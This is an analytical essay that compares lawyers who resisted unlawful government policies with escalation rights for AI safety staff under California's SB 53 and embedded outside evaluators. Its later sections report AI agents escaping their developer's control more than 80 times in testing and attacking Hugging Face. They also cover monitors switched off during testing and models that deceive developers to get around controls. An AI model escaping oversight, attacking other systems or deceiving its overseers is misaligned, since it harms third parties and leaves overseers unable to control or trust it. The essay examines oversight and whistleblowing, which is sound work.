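Keitel gave a milder account at the Nuremberg trial in 1946, recorded in TracesOfWar's *Morning session April 5, part 1*. He said he had asked Hitler to cancel the rules, and that Hitler refused because he did not expect the Soviets to treat German prisoners lawfully. Hitler may well have refused, but Keitel was on trial for his life, and nothing in his note suggests that he had agreed with Canaris. He also claimed that the prisoners were treated much better than the rules prescribed, but Germany captured about 5.7 million Soviet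 soldiers, and roughly three million of them died.

The Gestapo arrested Moltke in January 1944, and the regime hanged him a year later for his part in the resistance, not for his legal opinions. The 1941 protest had not helped the prisoners, but the Nuremberg judges quoted it as evidence against Keitel, wrote that it "correctly stated the legal position", and sentenced him to death.

### Mora and the interrogations at Guantánamo

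Alberto Mora was the general counsel of the US Navy. The fullest account of his dispute over detainee interrogations is his memorandum to the Navy's inspector general, *Statement for the Record* (Mora, 2004). On 17 December 2002, the head of the Navy's criminal investigators told him that military interrogators were abusing detainees at Guantánamo Bay. The Navy ran the base but not the interrogations, so Mora had no official responsibility for them, but he decided to look into the abuse anyway.

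Two days later the Army's general counsel showed him that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had approved harsh techniques on 2 December. They included stress positions, hooding, isolation and the use of detainees' phobias, such as a fear of dogs. The approval relied on a legal brief by Diane Beaver, a military lawyer at Guantánamo, who had found the techniques generally lawful. Beaver later told a Senate committee that she had expected senior experts to review her work and was shocked when the Pentagon relied on it.

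Mora took his objections to William Haynes, the Pentagon's general counsel. He argued that some of the techniques, alone or combined, could amount to torture, and that the rest were almost certainly cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, which was also unlawful. The approval also set no limits. Mora asked whether interrogators could keep a detainee in total darkness for a month, or hold him in a coffin. Haynes promised to think about it. Mora assumed that Rumsfeld had signed the approval through an oversight and went on holiday, confident that Haynes would correct it.

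On 6 January he learned that the abuse was continuing and began to recruit allies, including the Navy's under secretary, an aide to Rumsfeld and the other services' lawyers. On 15 January he sent Haynes an unsigned draft memorandum that called most of the techniques unlawful, and said he would sign it that afternoon unless Rumsfeld suspended them. Later that day Haynes returned the draft and said Rumsfeld was suspending them.

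The signed memorandum would have been lasting proof that the Navy's top lawyer had warned the Pentagon about torture. Mora's threat to sign it evidently mattered, but perhaps less than it seems, because Haynes had already told him on 10 January that changes might come the following week. The draft may only have hastened a decision that Rumsfeld was close to making.

On 17 January, two days after Mora's apparent victory, Rumsfeld set up a working group under the Air Force's general counsel, Mary Walker, to recommend new rules. Its members began their own legal analysis and warned in an early draft that some of the techniques would probably count as torture. But Haynes had asked for an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, a Justice Department office whose opinions the rest of the executive branch normally has to follow. John Yoo, one of its deputies, wrote that the criminal laws against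 assault and torture did not apply to military interrogations of enemy combatants in wartime. In his view, Congress could not restrict the president's power to order such interrogations.

Walker instructed the group to treat Yoo's opinion as authoritative, and its leaders began to reject contributions that conflicted with it. Mora warned Walker that the opinion was "fundamentally in error". She replied that she disagreed and believed Haynes did too. On 6 February, Mora asked Yoo whether the president could order torture. Yoo said yes, and added that Mora's contrary view was a matter of policy, not law. When Mora asked where he could discuss the policy, Yoo said he didn't know, but perhaps there in the Pentagon.

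Haynes could override Mora's objections without anyone refuting them, by getting a more convenient opinion from an office with higher standing. The Pentagon's lawyers then had to treat the question as closed. The senior lawyers of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines all objected in writing to the interrogation techniques, partly because using them exposed American troops to prosecution, but the group kept them on its list.

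Mora also made things easier for his opponents by saving his detailed objections for when the final report came round for clearance, which was the normal procedure. The Pentagon finished the report in April 2003 without sending it to him, and he did not find out until May 2004. He had also agreed at a meeting in February 2003 that a colour-coded chart of techniques complied with the law. His statement does not list the techniques on it, but Jane Dalton, the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, later called drafts of the group's chart "absolutely wrong legally".

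Mora lost in the working group, but the outcome was better than that defeat suggests. The group's draft report had recommended 36 techniques, including waterboarding. Rumsfeld approved 24 and left out waterboarding, stress positions and dogs. Mora believed the abuse had stopped in January 2003, but in August of that year Rumsfeld approved a much harsher plan for one detainee, Mohamedou Ould Slahi. In December 2003, Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told the Pentagon not to rely on Yoo's opinion. Mora stayed in his post until 2006.

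### Comey, Goldsmith and the surveillance programme

Goldsmith was already examining another of Yoo's opinions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some communications without the warrants that a 1978 surveillance law required. He renewed the programme every few weeks, and each time the attorney general, John Ashcroft, certified that the order was lawful.

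The inspectors general of five agencies later investigated. They gave Congress a classified report in July 2009, and a lawsuit by *The New York Times* led to the release of a partly declassified version, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2019). The inspectors general found that Ashcroft had signed the first certificate on the day he learned of the programme. Yoo had then written the legal opinions without his superior's knowledge, because the White House tightly restricted who could know. The Justice Department's inspector general called this reliance on one lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate".

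No law required Attorney General John Ashcroft to certify the warrantless wiretapping programme. The inspectors general explained that his certification gave it "a sense of legitimacy", according to emptywheel's *Working Thread on Warrantless Wiretapping IG Report* (2009). The White House wanted to assure the NSA, which was doing something new, that the attorney general had approved.

After Yoo left in 2003, Goldsmith and a colleague, Patrick Philbin, found two serious faults in his work. Yoo had not mentioned a provision of the surveillance law that let the government intercept communications without a warrant for 15 days after a declaration of war. That provision suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. He had also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, so his opinions did not cover what the agency was doing.

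Goldsmith persuaded the White House to let James Comey, the deputy attorney general, learn about the programme. Comey agreed with the criticisms. Ashcroft also agreed with them on 4 March 2004, but fell seriously ill later that day. Comey became acting attorney general a week before the programme was due to expire and refused to certify the next renewal unless the White House changed the programme.

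Vice President Dick Cheney told Comey that refusing to approve the renewal would put thousands of lives at risk. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, asked Goldsmith for a 30-day extension, but Goldsmith said he could not recommend one. On the evening of 10 March, Gonzales and Andrew Card, the chief of staff, took the renewal to Ashcroft in intensive care. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin got there first. According to Comey, Ashcroft set out his legal concerns from his bed, then pointed at Comey and said that Comey was the attorney general.

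Bush renewed the programme the next morning anyway, with a certificate from Gonzales. Comey and Goldsmith drafted letters of resignation, and Comey expected several other senior officials to leave with him. At about 1.30 on the morning of 12 March, the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, wrote by hand that he was withdrawing the FBI from the programme and would resign if Bush ordered the FBI to continue without further legal advice from the attorney general.

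Bush saw Comey and Mueller separately later that morning. Comey came away thinking Bush's staff had not fully informed him of the objections, although the staff had known of them for weeks. Bush told Mueller to work with Comey on the legal problems. Five days later, Bush stopped the activities that the Justice Department considered unlawful and modified others.

The timing strongly suggests that the threatened resignations changed Bush's mind. Losing the FBI director and much of the Justice Department's leadership eight months before an election would have been a political disaster for him. But he also seems to have heard the objections properly for the first time that morning, so the threat may have worked partly by getting two officials a private conversation with him.

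Their success had limits. On 12 March, Comey decided not to order the FBI out of the programme, because Goldsmith advised that Bush's view of the law bound everyone in the executive branch. Most of the programme continued under a new legal opinion. According to later disclosures, the main activity that stopped was the bulk collection of internet metadata, such as who e-mailed whom. It resumed in July 2004 with a secret court's approval. A judge could now refuse the collection, but critics can fairly say that the lawyers had found a sounder legal basis for mass surveillance.

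Bush dismissed neither man. Goldsmith left that summer to teach at Harvard, and Comey left in 2005.

### Wood, Wilmshurst and the Iraq war

Michael Wood was the chief legal adviser at Britain's Foreign Office before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, and Elizabeth Wilmshurst was one of his deputies. The Chilcot inquiry, which reported in 2016, published their advice. Neither could block the war, because the government's final legal authority was the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith.

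The dispute was about who could decide that Iraq had missed its final chance to disarm. The UN Security Council had authorised force in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. In November 2002, in Resolution 1441, the council gave Iraq that final chance and said it would meet to consider any further breach. The US government argued that a breach would revive the 1990 authorisation. Wood and his colleagues argued that only the council could decide to use force.

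In January 2003, Wood warned the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, that an invasion without the council's authority would amount to the crime of aggression. Straw answered, "I note your advice, but I do not accept it." He considered international law uncertain and recalled that as home secretary he had sometimes gone ahead against legal advice and then won in court. That was a poor comparison, since no court was likely to rule on the invasion before it happened. Lord Goldsmith told Straw that government lawyers who thought a course unlawful had a duty to say so. But his own advice was changing:

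- On 14 January, his draft advice was that Britain needed a further decision by the council.
- By 12 February, after he had talked to Britain's UN ambassador and to the Bush administration's lawyers, he thought there was a reasonable case that it did not.
- On 7 March, his formal advice kept the reasonable case but described a second resolution as the safest legal course and warned that a court might disagree.
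- On 13 March, he decided that the better view was that the invasion would be lawful without one.

Between 7 and 17 March, Admiral Michael Boyce, the head of the armed forces, asked for a clear assurance that the war would be lawful. On 17 March, Lord Goldsmith gave Parliament a short statement that left out his doubts. The cabinet never saw his advice of 7 March.

Lord Goldsmith told the inquiry that the history of the negotiations had persuaded him. His account is plausible because much of that history was unpublished. But he had heard it from British and American officials, whose governments favoured the reading he adopted, and he had not asked the French, who rejected it.

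Wilmshurst resigned on 18 March, two days before the invasion. She wrote that she could not agree it was lawful without a second resolution. She later testified that all the Foreign Office lawyers working on the question had shared her view. Wood stayed until 2006. Chilcot did not rule on whether the war was lawful, but found the government's process for settling its legal basis "far from satisfactory".

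Wilmshurst's resignation kept her from taking part in what she believed was a crime, but it could hardly have stopped the war. She left on the day the House of Commons voted for war and did not campaign publicly. The public learned in 2005 that her letter also described the attorney general's change of position. Members of Parliament would have found that useful before they voted, although revealing it then would have breached government confidentiality.

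### The United States in 2025

On 21 February 2025, Pete Hegseth, the Trump administration's defence secretary, announced that he was replacing the judge advocates general, the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He acted without waiting for them to object, and he did not accuse them of giving any specific bad advice. He said he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and "don't exist to attempt to be roadblocks to anything".

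In 2004, after the dispute over interrogations, Congress barred officials from interfering with military lawyers' independent advice. But the law did not protect the lawyers from dismissal. Their successors were still free to object, but they knew they could be dismissed as their predecessors had been.

That autumn, NBC News reported that the senior military lawyer at the command responsible for Latin America had doubted that air strikes on suspected drug boats were legal. More senior officials, including some at the Office of Legal Counsel, had reportedly overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers who knew of the operations had raised such concerns. If the report is right, the officials replaced his opinion with another, much as Haynes had done in 2003.

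Danielle Sassoon was the acting US attorney in Manhattan. On 10 February 2025, Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, told her to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams, in a way that would let the government bring them again. Bove said he had not assessed the strength of the evidence. He argued that the case interfered with the mayor's re-election campaign and kept him from helping to enforce immigration law.

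Sassoon wrote to the attorney general, Pam Bondi, that dropping the charges against the mayor looked like trading leniency for political help, which the mayor's lawyer denied. Sassoon resigned on 13 February. Bove accused her of insubordination and gave the case to a unit in Washington, where several more prosecutors resigned. At least seven left in all. One of the remaining lawyers signed the request to drop the charges, reportedly to protect his colleagues, and Bove signed it too.

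Judge Dale Ho could not make the government prosecute. In April 2025, he dismissed the charges permanently, so that the government could not use them to pressure Adams, and wrote that "everything here smacks of a bargain". The resignations did not save the prosecution, but they helped alert the court and took away some of the administration's leverage over the mayor.

In April 2025, Erez Reuveni, a senior immigration lawyer at the Justice Department, conceded to a judge that the government should not have deported a Maryland man, Kilmar Abrego Garcia, to El Salvador. An immigration official had already sworn that the deportation was an error. The department suspended Reuveni over the concession the next day and soon dismissed him. Attorney General Pam Bondi said the department's lawyers had to argue zealously for the United States. Reuveni says he had also refused to sign a brief calling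 Abrego Garcia a terrorist, because he did not think the evidence supported that claim.

In a June 2025 disclosure to Congress and the department's inspector general, Reuveni alleged that Bove had told colleagues in March that they might have to tell the courts "fuck you" and ignore an order stopping deportation flights. Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, called the claims false, and Bove testified that he had never advised anyone to violate a court order. Reuveni then produced messages in which colleagues appeared to refer to the remark. The messages make it more likely that Bove said something of the kind, but they do not prove what he meant.

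The Senate confirmed Bove as an appeals judge in July 2025 by 50 votes to 49. That December, an appeals court paused a contempt inquiry into the deportation flights, days before Reuveni was due to testify. Abrego Garcia returned to the United States in June 2025 after the Supreme Court told the government to facilitate his release. He then faced smuggling charges, which he denied.

### What made resistance work

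The table leaves out the removal of the judge advocates general, because it did not respond to a known objection.

| Case | Did the policy need a lawyer's signature? | Who acted together? | Written record | Powerful ally | Policy | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltke, 1941 | No | A few colleagues | Protest to Keitel | Canaris | Unchanged | Executed in 1945 for other resistance |
| Mora, January 2003 | No | Several Navy officials | Unsigned draft | Possibly Haynes | Suspended | Kept his post |
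| Mora and the military lawyers, February to April 2003 | No | The services' top lawyers | Several memoranda | None | Milder than the draft | Mora kept his post |
| Comey and Goldsmith, 2004 | By custom; Gonzales signed | Justice Department and FBI leaders | Memoranda, draft resignations | Mueller | Partly stopped, later resumed with court approval | Kept their posts |
| Wood and Wilmshurst, 2003 | Yes, but the attorney general's | The Foreign Office's lawyers | Memoranda | None | War went ahead | Wilmshurst resigned |
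| Sassoon, 2025 | Yes; others signed | At least seven prosecutors | Letter to Bondi | None in government | Charges dropped, but permanently | Resigned |
| Reuveni, 2025 | Yes, on a brief; others could sign | Mostly alone | Disclosure after dismissal | None in government | Courts ordered the government to act | Dismissed |

Requiring a lawyer's signature gives the lawyer power only if nobody else can sign instead. Gonzales signed in Comey's place, and Bove found a prosecutor to sign in Sassoon's. Before the Challenger launch, a Thiokol vice-president also signed in Allan McDonald's place. Lord Goldsmith's signature mattered most in these cases, because Boyce wanted his assurance before sending troops into battle. But that made it more important for the government to obtain a favourable opinion from him. A signature requirement therefore puts pressure on the person who must sign, and it is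 useful only if that person can withstand the pressure.

Lawyers acted together in the clearest success, the surveillance dispute, but also in several failures. The Foreign Office's lawyers were unanimous, as were the top military lawyers in 2003, and neither group prevailed. The Adams case led to more resignations than the surveillance dispute, in which nobody had to leave. Comey's group differed because Bush badly needed some of its members to stay. The administration in 2025 apparently thought it could do without the Adams prosecutors, and may even have preferred to lose them.

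Written objections seldom changed a decision at the time. Mora's draft was the exception, because he had not yet signed it and Haynes could still keep it out of the files. Once a lawyer has filed a memorandum, the official who receives it has less reason to negotiate. But the record can matter a great deal later if someone independent reads it, as the Nuremberg judges and Judge Ho did. A lawyer who wants to influence the decision and also leave a record could show the official a draft first and file it if nothing changes.

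The best single explanation for why some of these lawyers succeeded is probably that they had a powerful ally on whom the decision-maker depended. Mueller's agency took part in the surveillance programme, and his departure would have caused a scandal. Canaris ran an intelligence service but had no comparable leverage over Keitel or Hitler.

The size of the request also matters. Comey wanted Bush to change part of a programme, and Mora wanted Rumsfeld to withdraw some techniques used on a small number of prisoners. Both leaders could give way and keep most of what they wanted. Wood was in effect asking the government to call off an invasion when the troops were already in the Gulf. Dropping the Adams case was a small matter by comparison, but the administration still refused to give way.

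The table includes only a few famous cases. When lawyers talked a minister out of something in a brief meeting, no inquiry followed, so resistance may succeed more often than it does in these cases.

### Whether officials should resist elected leaders

Bove replied to Sassoon that she had no discretion to set her reading of the Constitution against the policies of "a democratically elected President and a Senate-confirmed Attorney General". Unlike a president, a career lawyer who blocks what people voted for cannot be voted out. A lawyer can also present a political preference as a legal objection, perhaps without noticing. And someone has to settle the government's position when its lawyers disagree, a role that an executive order of February 2025 gives to the president and the attorney general for the whole executive branch.

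This is a good argument against secret obstruction, such as losing a file or leaking a plan to stop it, but it is much weaker against the lawyers described here. Nearly all of them told their superiors what they thought and let them decide. Wilmshurst and Sassoon resigned and let others do the work. Even Goldsmith, who thought part of the programme had no legal basis, advised in 2004 that Bush's legal determination bound the executive branch.

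Elections also don't give leaders authority to break laws passed by elected legislators. Yoo's opinions let Bush's officials set aside acts of Congress in secret, so voters could not judge the choice. Britain had a milder version of this problem, because Parliament voted on the war without seeing the attorney general's doubts. A leader who relies on an arguable legal view has a stronger claim to democratic authority if the legislature knows how open to dispute that view is.

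Cases are hardest when the law is uncertain. The attorney general's final view on Iraq was a minority view among international lawyers, but not absurd. An adviser who threatens to resign over every such question is trying to take the decision from the minister. Wilmshurst had a better reason to resign than most, because she thought the likely error was a war of aggression, which nobody could undo.

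### Where the comparison with a company fails

The democratic objection to lawyers resisting official policy is weaker in a company. Voters didn't elect Sam Altman or Mark Zuckerberg to weigh the public's safety against their products, so a general counsel who resists them isn't overriding the voters' choice.

A company also gains less from a convenient legal opinion than a government does. Yoo's opinions bound other officials and made it unlikely that the government would prosecute anyone who relied on them. An AI developer can look for a law firm that will give it a favourable opinion, which may help to show good faith but does not bind a court or a regulator. A government could also keep a surveillance programme away from judges for years, whereas people who think a company's product has hurt them can often sue.

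Company lawyers are worse off than government lawyers in other ways. Inspectors general had a legal mandate to investigate the surveillance programme, and a public inquiry could publish Wood's memoranda. A private developer has no equivalent unless it or a legislature creates one. Many career officials can also challenge a dismissal more easily than at-will employees can, although that did not keep Reuveni in his job.

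Employees of an AI developer may have more collective power than government lawyers because the company depends heavily on a few experts. OpenAI's staff used this power in 2023 to bring back Altman, whose return also protected the value of their shares. But a safety or legal team that threatened to resign over a release would probably be asking its colleagues to risk money.

Bush would also have had to explain a wave of resignations to Congress and the press in an election year. A chief executive whose general counsel resigns has to explain the departure mainly to the board, because the lawyer must keep the reason for it confidential.

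## Escalation rights inside the company and beyond it

Alberto Mora could take his objections to the Pentagon's general counsel because he was senior enough to ask for a meeting. Most safety researchers can't get a top executive's attention that way, so they need an escalation right, which is a recognised entitlement to take a concern past their manager to a higher or outside authority.

### From an open door to a right

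An employee who is worried about a model can take the concern to roughly six places: their manager, an executive, an internal reporting channel, the board or one of its committees, a regulator, or the public. A manager understands the model and could perhaps fix the fault within days, but may also be the person who promised the launch date. A regulator has no stake in the launch, but may need a month to understand the complaint. The employee's personal risk also grows from the first of these options to the last, from an awkward conversation with a manager to a possible lawsuit for talking to a newspaper.

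Companies often say that their doors are open at the first few of these steps. Suppose an evaluator finds that the software monitoring a model under test was off for 3 of 20 runs. The open door becomes a right only if she has:

- a named recipient, so that her report does not sit in a shared inbox that nobody owns;
- a duty on that person to answer, so that they cannot reject the report by ignoring it;
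- a deadline, since an answer after the launch is of little use;
- a record, so that nobody can later claim she never raised the matter;
- a way around the person she is complaining about, who may have switched the monitor off.

None of this obliges anyone to agree with her. It gets her a hearing from somebody whose interests differ from her manager's.

OpenAI's dealings with outside security researchers show that a channel can exist and still fall short of this. The New York Times reports that in September 2026 the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a serious flaw to OpenAI's bug bounty programme. On a compromised device, the flaw exposed a ChatGPT user's entire private chat logs. The report languished until Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, wrote directly to friends at the company and to Dane Stuckey, its chief information security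 officer, who all responded. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid the group $500. Wardle got a result because he knew people at the company. A junior employee with a complaint about somebody senior probably has fewer useful contacts and more to lose by writing to them.

### What California's SB 53 gives safety staff

California turned some of these steps into rights with SB 53, which came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it protects whistleblowers. Most of the terms in its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), are narrower than they sound.

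The whistleblower rules apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

- harm that follows when a catastrophic risk comes true;
- a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone;
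- tampering with a model's weights, or theft of them, that leads to death, injury or property damage;
- a model's deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic" here means that the developer's model foreseeably contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escape the control of its developer or user.

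A covered employee may disclose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from such a risk, or a breach of the act's transparency rules, such as a failure to follow the published framework. The employee does not need proof but must have reasonable cause to believe the information shows such a danger or breach. The developer may not punish the employee for the disclosure or use a contract or policy to prevent it.

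The right to report a danger is broader than any in the lawyers' rules, which mostly depend on a legal violation. A safety researcher with good reason to fear mass casualties from a model just under the company's threshold could tell the state's attorney general even if the release was lawful, while the company's lawyers mostly could not.

Under the act, a covered employee can report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or any covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct it. The employee doesn't have to try the company first, and can also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending one each year that the employee acknowledges.

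Large developers, those whose revenue together with their affiliates' passed $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also run a reasonable internal process through which a covered employee can report anonymously. The employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, which is a lower standard. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and on what it has done, so it needs a way to reach someone whose name it doesn't know. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

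This is the first escalation route in the AI industry that nearly has all five parts of a right, though two of them are weak. The company has a deadline for giving updates but none for reaching a decision, so it could write "investigation continuing" month after month while the model ships. A court might eventually find that unreasonable. The way around an accused executive is also weak. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company no longer has to show it to that person, but the act does not forbid doing so.

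The act's fines cover its transparency rules but not the anonymous channel, so an employee whose report went unanswered would probably have to sue. The act gives employees much more help in retaliation cases. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to a demotion, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have demoted them anyway. A judge can also order temporary relief, and must consider the effect on frightened colleagues when deciding whether to grant it.

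Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the act with protecting internal reports and making companies post employees' rights in the workplace, but her title indicates that she thinks it falls short.

### Who and what the law leaves out

An engineer who trains models and notices that one has been deleting its own logs may not be a covered employee under SB 53, because her job is to make the model work. If she isn't covered, she can still report that the developer broke the act, because SB 53 leaves her rights under California's general whistleblower law intact. But SB 53 does not protect her for reporting a danger that is lawful. This is odd, since the people who build a model are often the first to see it misbehave.

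The boundary gets harder to draw as companies move safety work into research teams. An embedded researcher who spends four days a week on training and one on safeguards is probably covered, but an employer could dispute that. If safety is everyone's job, as Elon Musk says it is at xAI, either nearly all staff qualify or the company can claim that hardly anyone does.

The act also refers only to employees, not to outside assessors or to contractors, who might spend months attacking a model's safeguards.

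Many serious harms are too small or too spread out to count as catastrophic risks under the act. A chatbot that encouraged a hundred teenagers to starve themselves in separate conversations would not qualify, because no single incident would hurt more than 50 people. A warning about the sycophantic GPT-4o update or Meta's romantic chatbots would have been hard to fit under the danger ground for the same reason. The act also excludes lawful federal government activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a researcher worried about a model built for the military might not be protected.

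An employee relying on the other ground, a broken promise, has to check which document contains the promise. For OpenAI, the document that counts under California's SB 53 is its *Frontier Governance Framework*. An employee who saw executives skip the Safety Advisory Group might have no SB 53 violation to report if the promise to consult that group appears only in another document.

SB 53's list of recipients leaves out journalists, the public and outside assessors. There is a good reason to leave out journalists, because a report about a catastrophic risk may explain how to cause the catastrophe, and the attorney general can handle it more safely than a newspaper can. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and the attorney general must weigh trade secrets and public safety before passing one to other officials. But the act does not require the attorney general to investigate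 or to answer the employee. If the attorney general does nothing, the act offers no protected next step outside government.

Nobody has yet published figures on how often employees use these rights. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual anonymised summary of the employee reports his office has reviewed. Companies need not publish how many reports they receive through their own channels, where most complaints presumably start. If the first summary shows no reports, developers may have been fixing problems internally, employees may have been scared to report, or few may have read the notice.

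### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The case of two OpenAI employees can be used to test these steps. Months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, the two e-mailed executives to warn them about weak monitoring. They were told that testing had to go ahead to keep the release on time. The New York Times saw their e-mails. The employees said anonymously that OpenAI then added no security measures. Two employees also told the newspaper that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that managers dismissed their questions or acted on them too slowly.

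OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company has internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also conceded "a need to move faster". His quoted reply doesn't dispute the e-mails. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its framing with some care, but not to doubt messages it has seen.

According to the Times's own account, executives answered the two employees and said no, though the paper writes that they ignored them. The employees had used the first two steps and, on paper, had got a recipient, a reply and a record. But no one without responsibility for the launch considered their warning.

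Some allowance for hindsight is fair. A company that tests models this intensively probably gets many complaints about security, most of which do not precede an international scandal. The employees warned about poor monitoring in general and, as far as the Times reports, did not predict an attack on another company. Still, the executives reportedly cited the schedule and did not answer the warning by saying that the monitoring was good enough.

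The two could have escalated to Sam Altman, among others. Employees told the Times that Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the day-to-day security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved. Altman could have overruled Stuckey and Brockman, but he had the same interest in protecting the launch.

If the warnings came in the spring of 2026, SB 53 was already in force, and OpenAI is large enough that the law required it to have an anonymous reporting channel. A report made through that channel would have reached the company's directors within a quarter. Zico Kolter should also have seen it, because as chair of the Safety and Security Committee he receives whatever the directors receive. This was probably the most promising route, because it led to someone who understood the evidence and had the power to act on it.

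The channel was also slow. If OpenAI counts calendar quarters, a report filed in mid-April would have had to reach directors by the end of June, about two weeks before the attack. A report filed on 1 July could have waited until the end of September. The channel would also have offered little anonymity to two people who had already made the same complaint to executives in signed e-mails. An employee who expects to need anonymity has to use the channel first and give up the quick, friendly step of telling the boss.

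The Times doesn't give enough facts to tell whether the act would have protected them. They would have needed jobs that involved managing these risks, and reason to fear something on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The test is what an employee could reasonably believe beforehand, so a poorly monitored model that is good at hacking might qualify, even though the attack itself probably came nowhere near that scale. They could more easily have argued that the company breached its published framework or made a misleading public statement about monitoring.

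### What an employee can tell a regulator

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging something close to what the employees had warned about. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during testing, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also claims that the company broke its own internal policies. No court has tested these allegations. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, and that the suit singles it out for something every major developer has found.

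Bonta opened his formal investigation in September, two months after the attack. If one of the employees had called his hotline in the spring, he would have had a reason to start asking questions before the attack. His staff might have struggled to judge whether the monitoring was adequate, and a fine under SB 53 would not have stopped a test. But he could have sought a court order, as he has since done under the state's older laws on public nuisance and unfair competition.

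An inside source would also help him make narrower demands for records. His complaint accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A company can argue for months over a demand for all its records on monitoring, but it has much less room to contest a demand for one e-mail sent to a named executive on a known date.

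According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. A loss of control that doesn't kill or injure anyone counts only if it fits one of the law's other categories. Most of these incidents probably did not have to be reported, so the state depends on what employees choose to tell it about such near misses.

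### Outside assessors as a route

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a developer for weeks or months. They could in principle supply what the two employees lacked, someone who could understand a complaint about monitoring and had no launch date to meet. Anthropic proposed this arrangement for itself in September 2026, and Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies promised the assessors access like an employee's.

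Anthropic published its terms with METR in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question these without revealing the redacted material.

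METR has no access to customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The exclusion of privileged information matters for safety staff because METR may never see a warning that a researcher sends to the legal department for advice, even though METR works in the same building.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and METR is the only one at the most open level. Evaluators at the middle level get less access but can also publish without Anthropic's approval. Those at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at the lowest level by reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. If an employee told SecureBio about a biological danger, SecureBio would need Anthropic's permission to make it public.

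OpenAI had already let outsiders in twice that summer, on tighter terms. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than a human researcher's. (Mother Jones' publisher is also suing OpenAI.)

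In the other exercise, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to test OpenAI's monitoring. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the evaluators, whose company-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary.

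On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said the work also supported its commitments under the White House accord. The engagements differ widely, and METR's engagement with OpenAI is much narrower than its engagement with Anthropic.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limit |
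|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, where METR had proposed a broad survey |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
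| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI and is allowed to explain the limits of its work publicly. This right is valuable because readers who know what Apollo could not check will not mistake its silence for approval.

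But the rules on staff make Apollo a poor place to take a complaint. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Suppose an engineer who isn't pre-approved wants to tell Apollo that her manager switched off a monitor for three weeks. OpenAI would have to learn that she wants to talk to Apollo before she could do so, which is almost the reverse of SB 53's anonymous channel.

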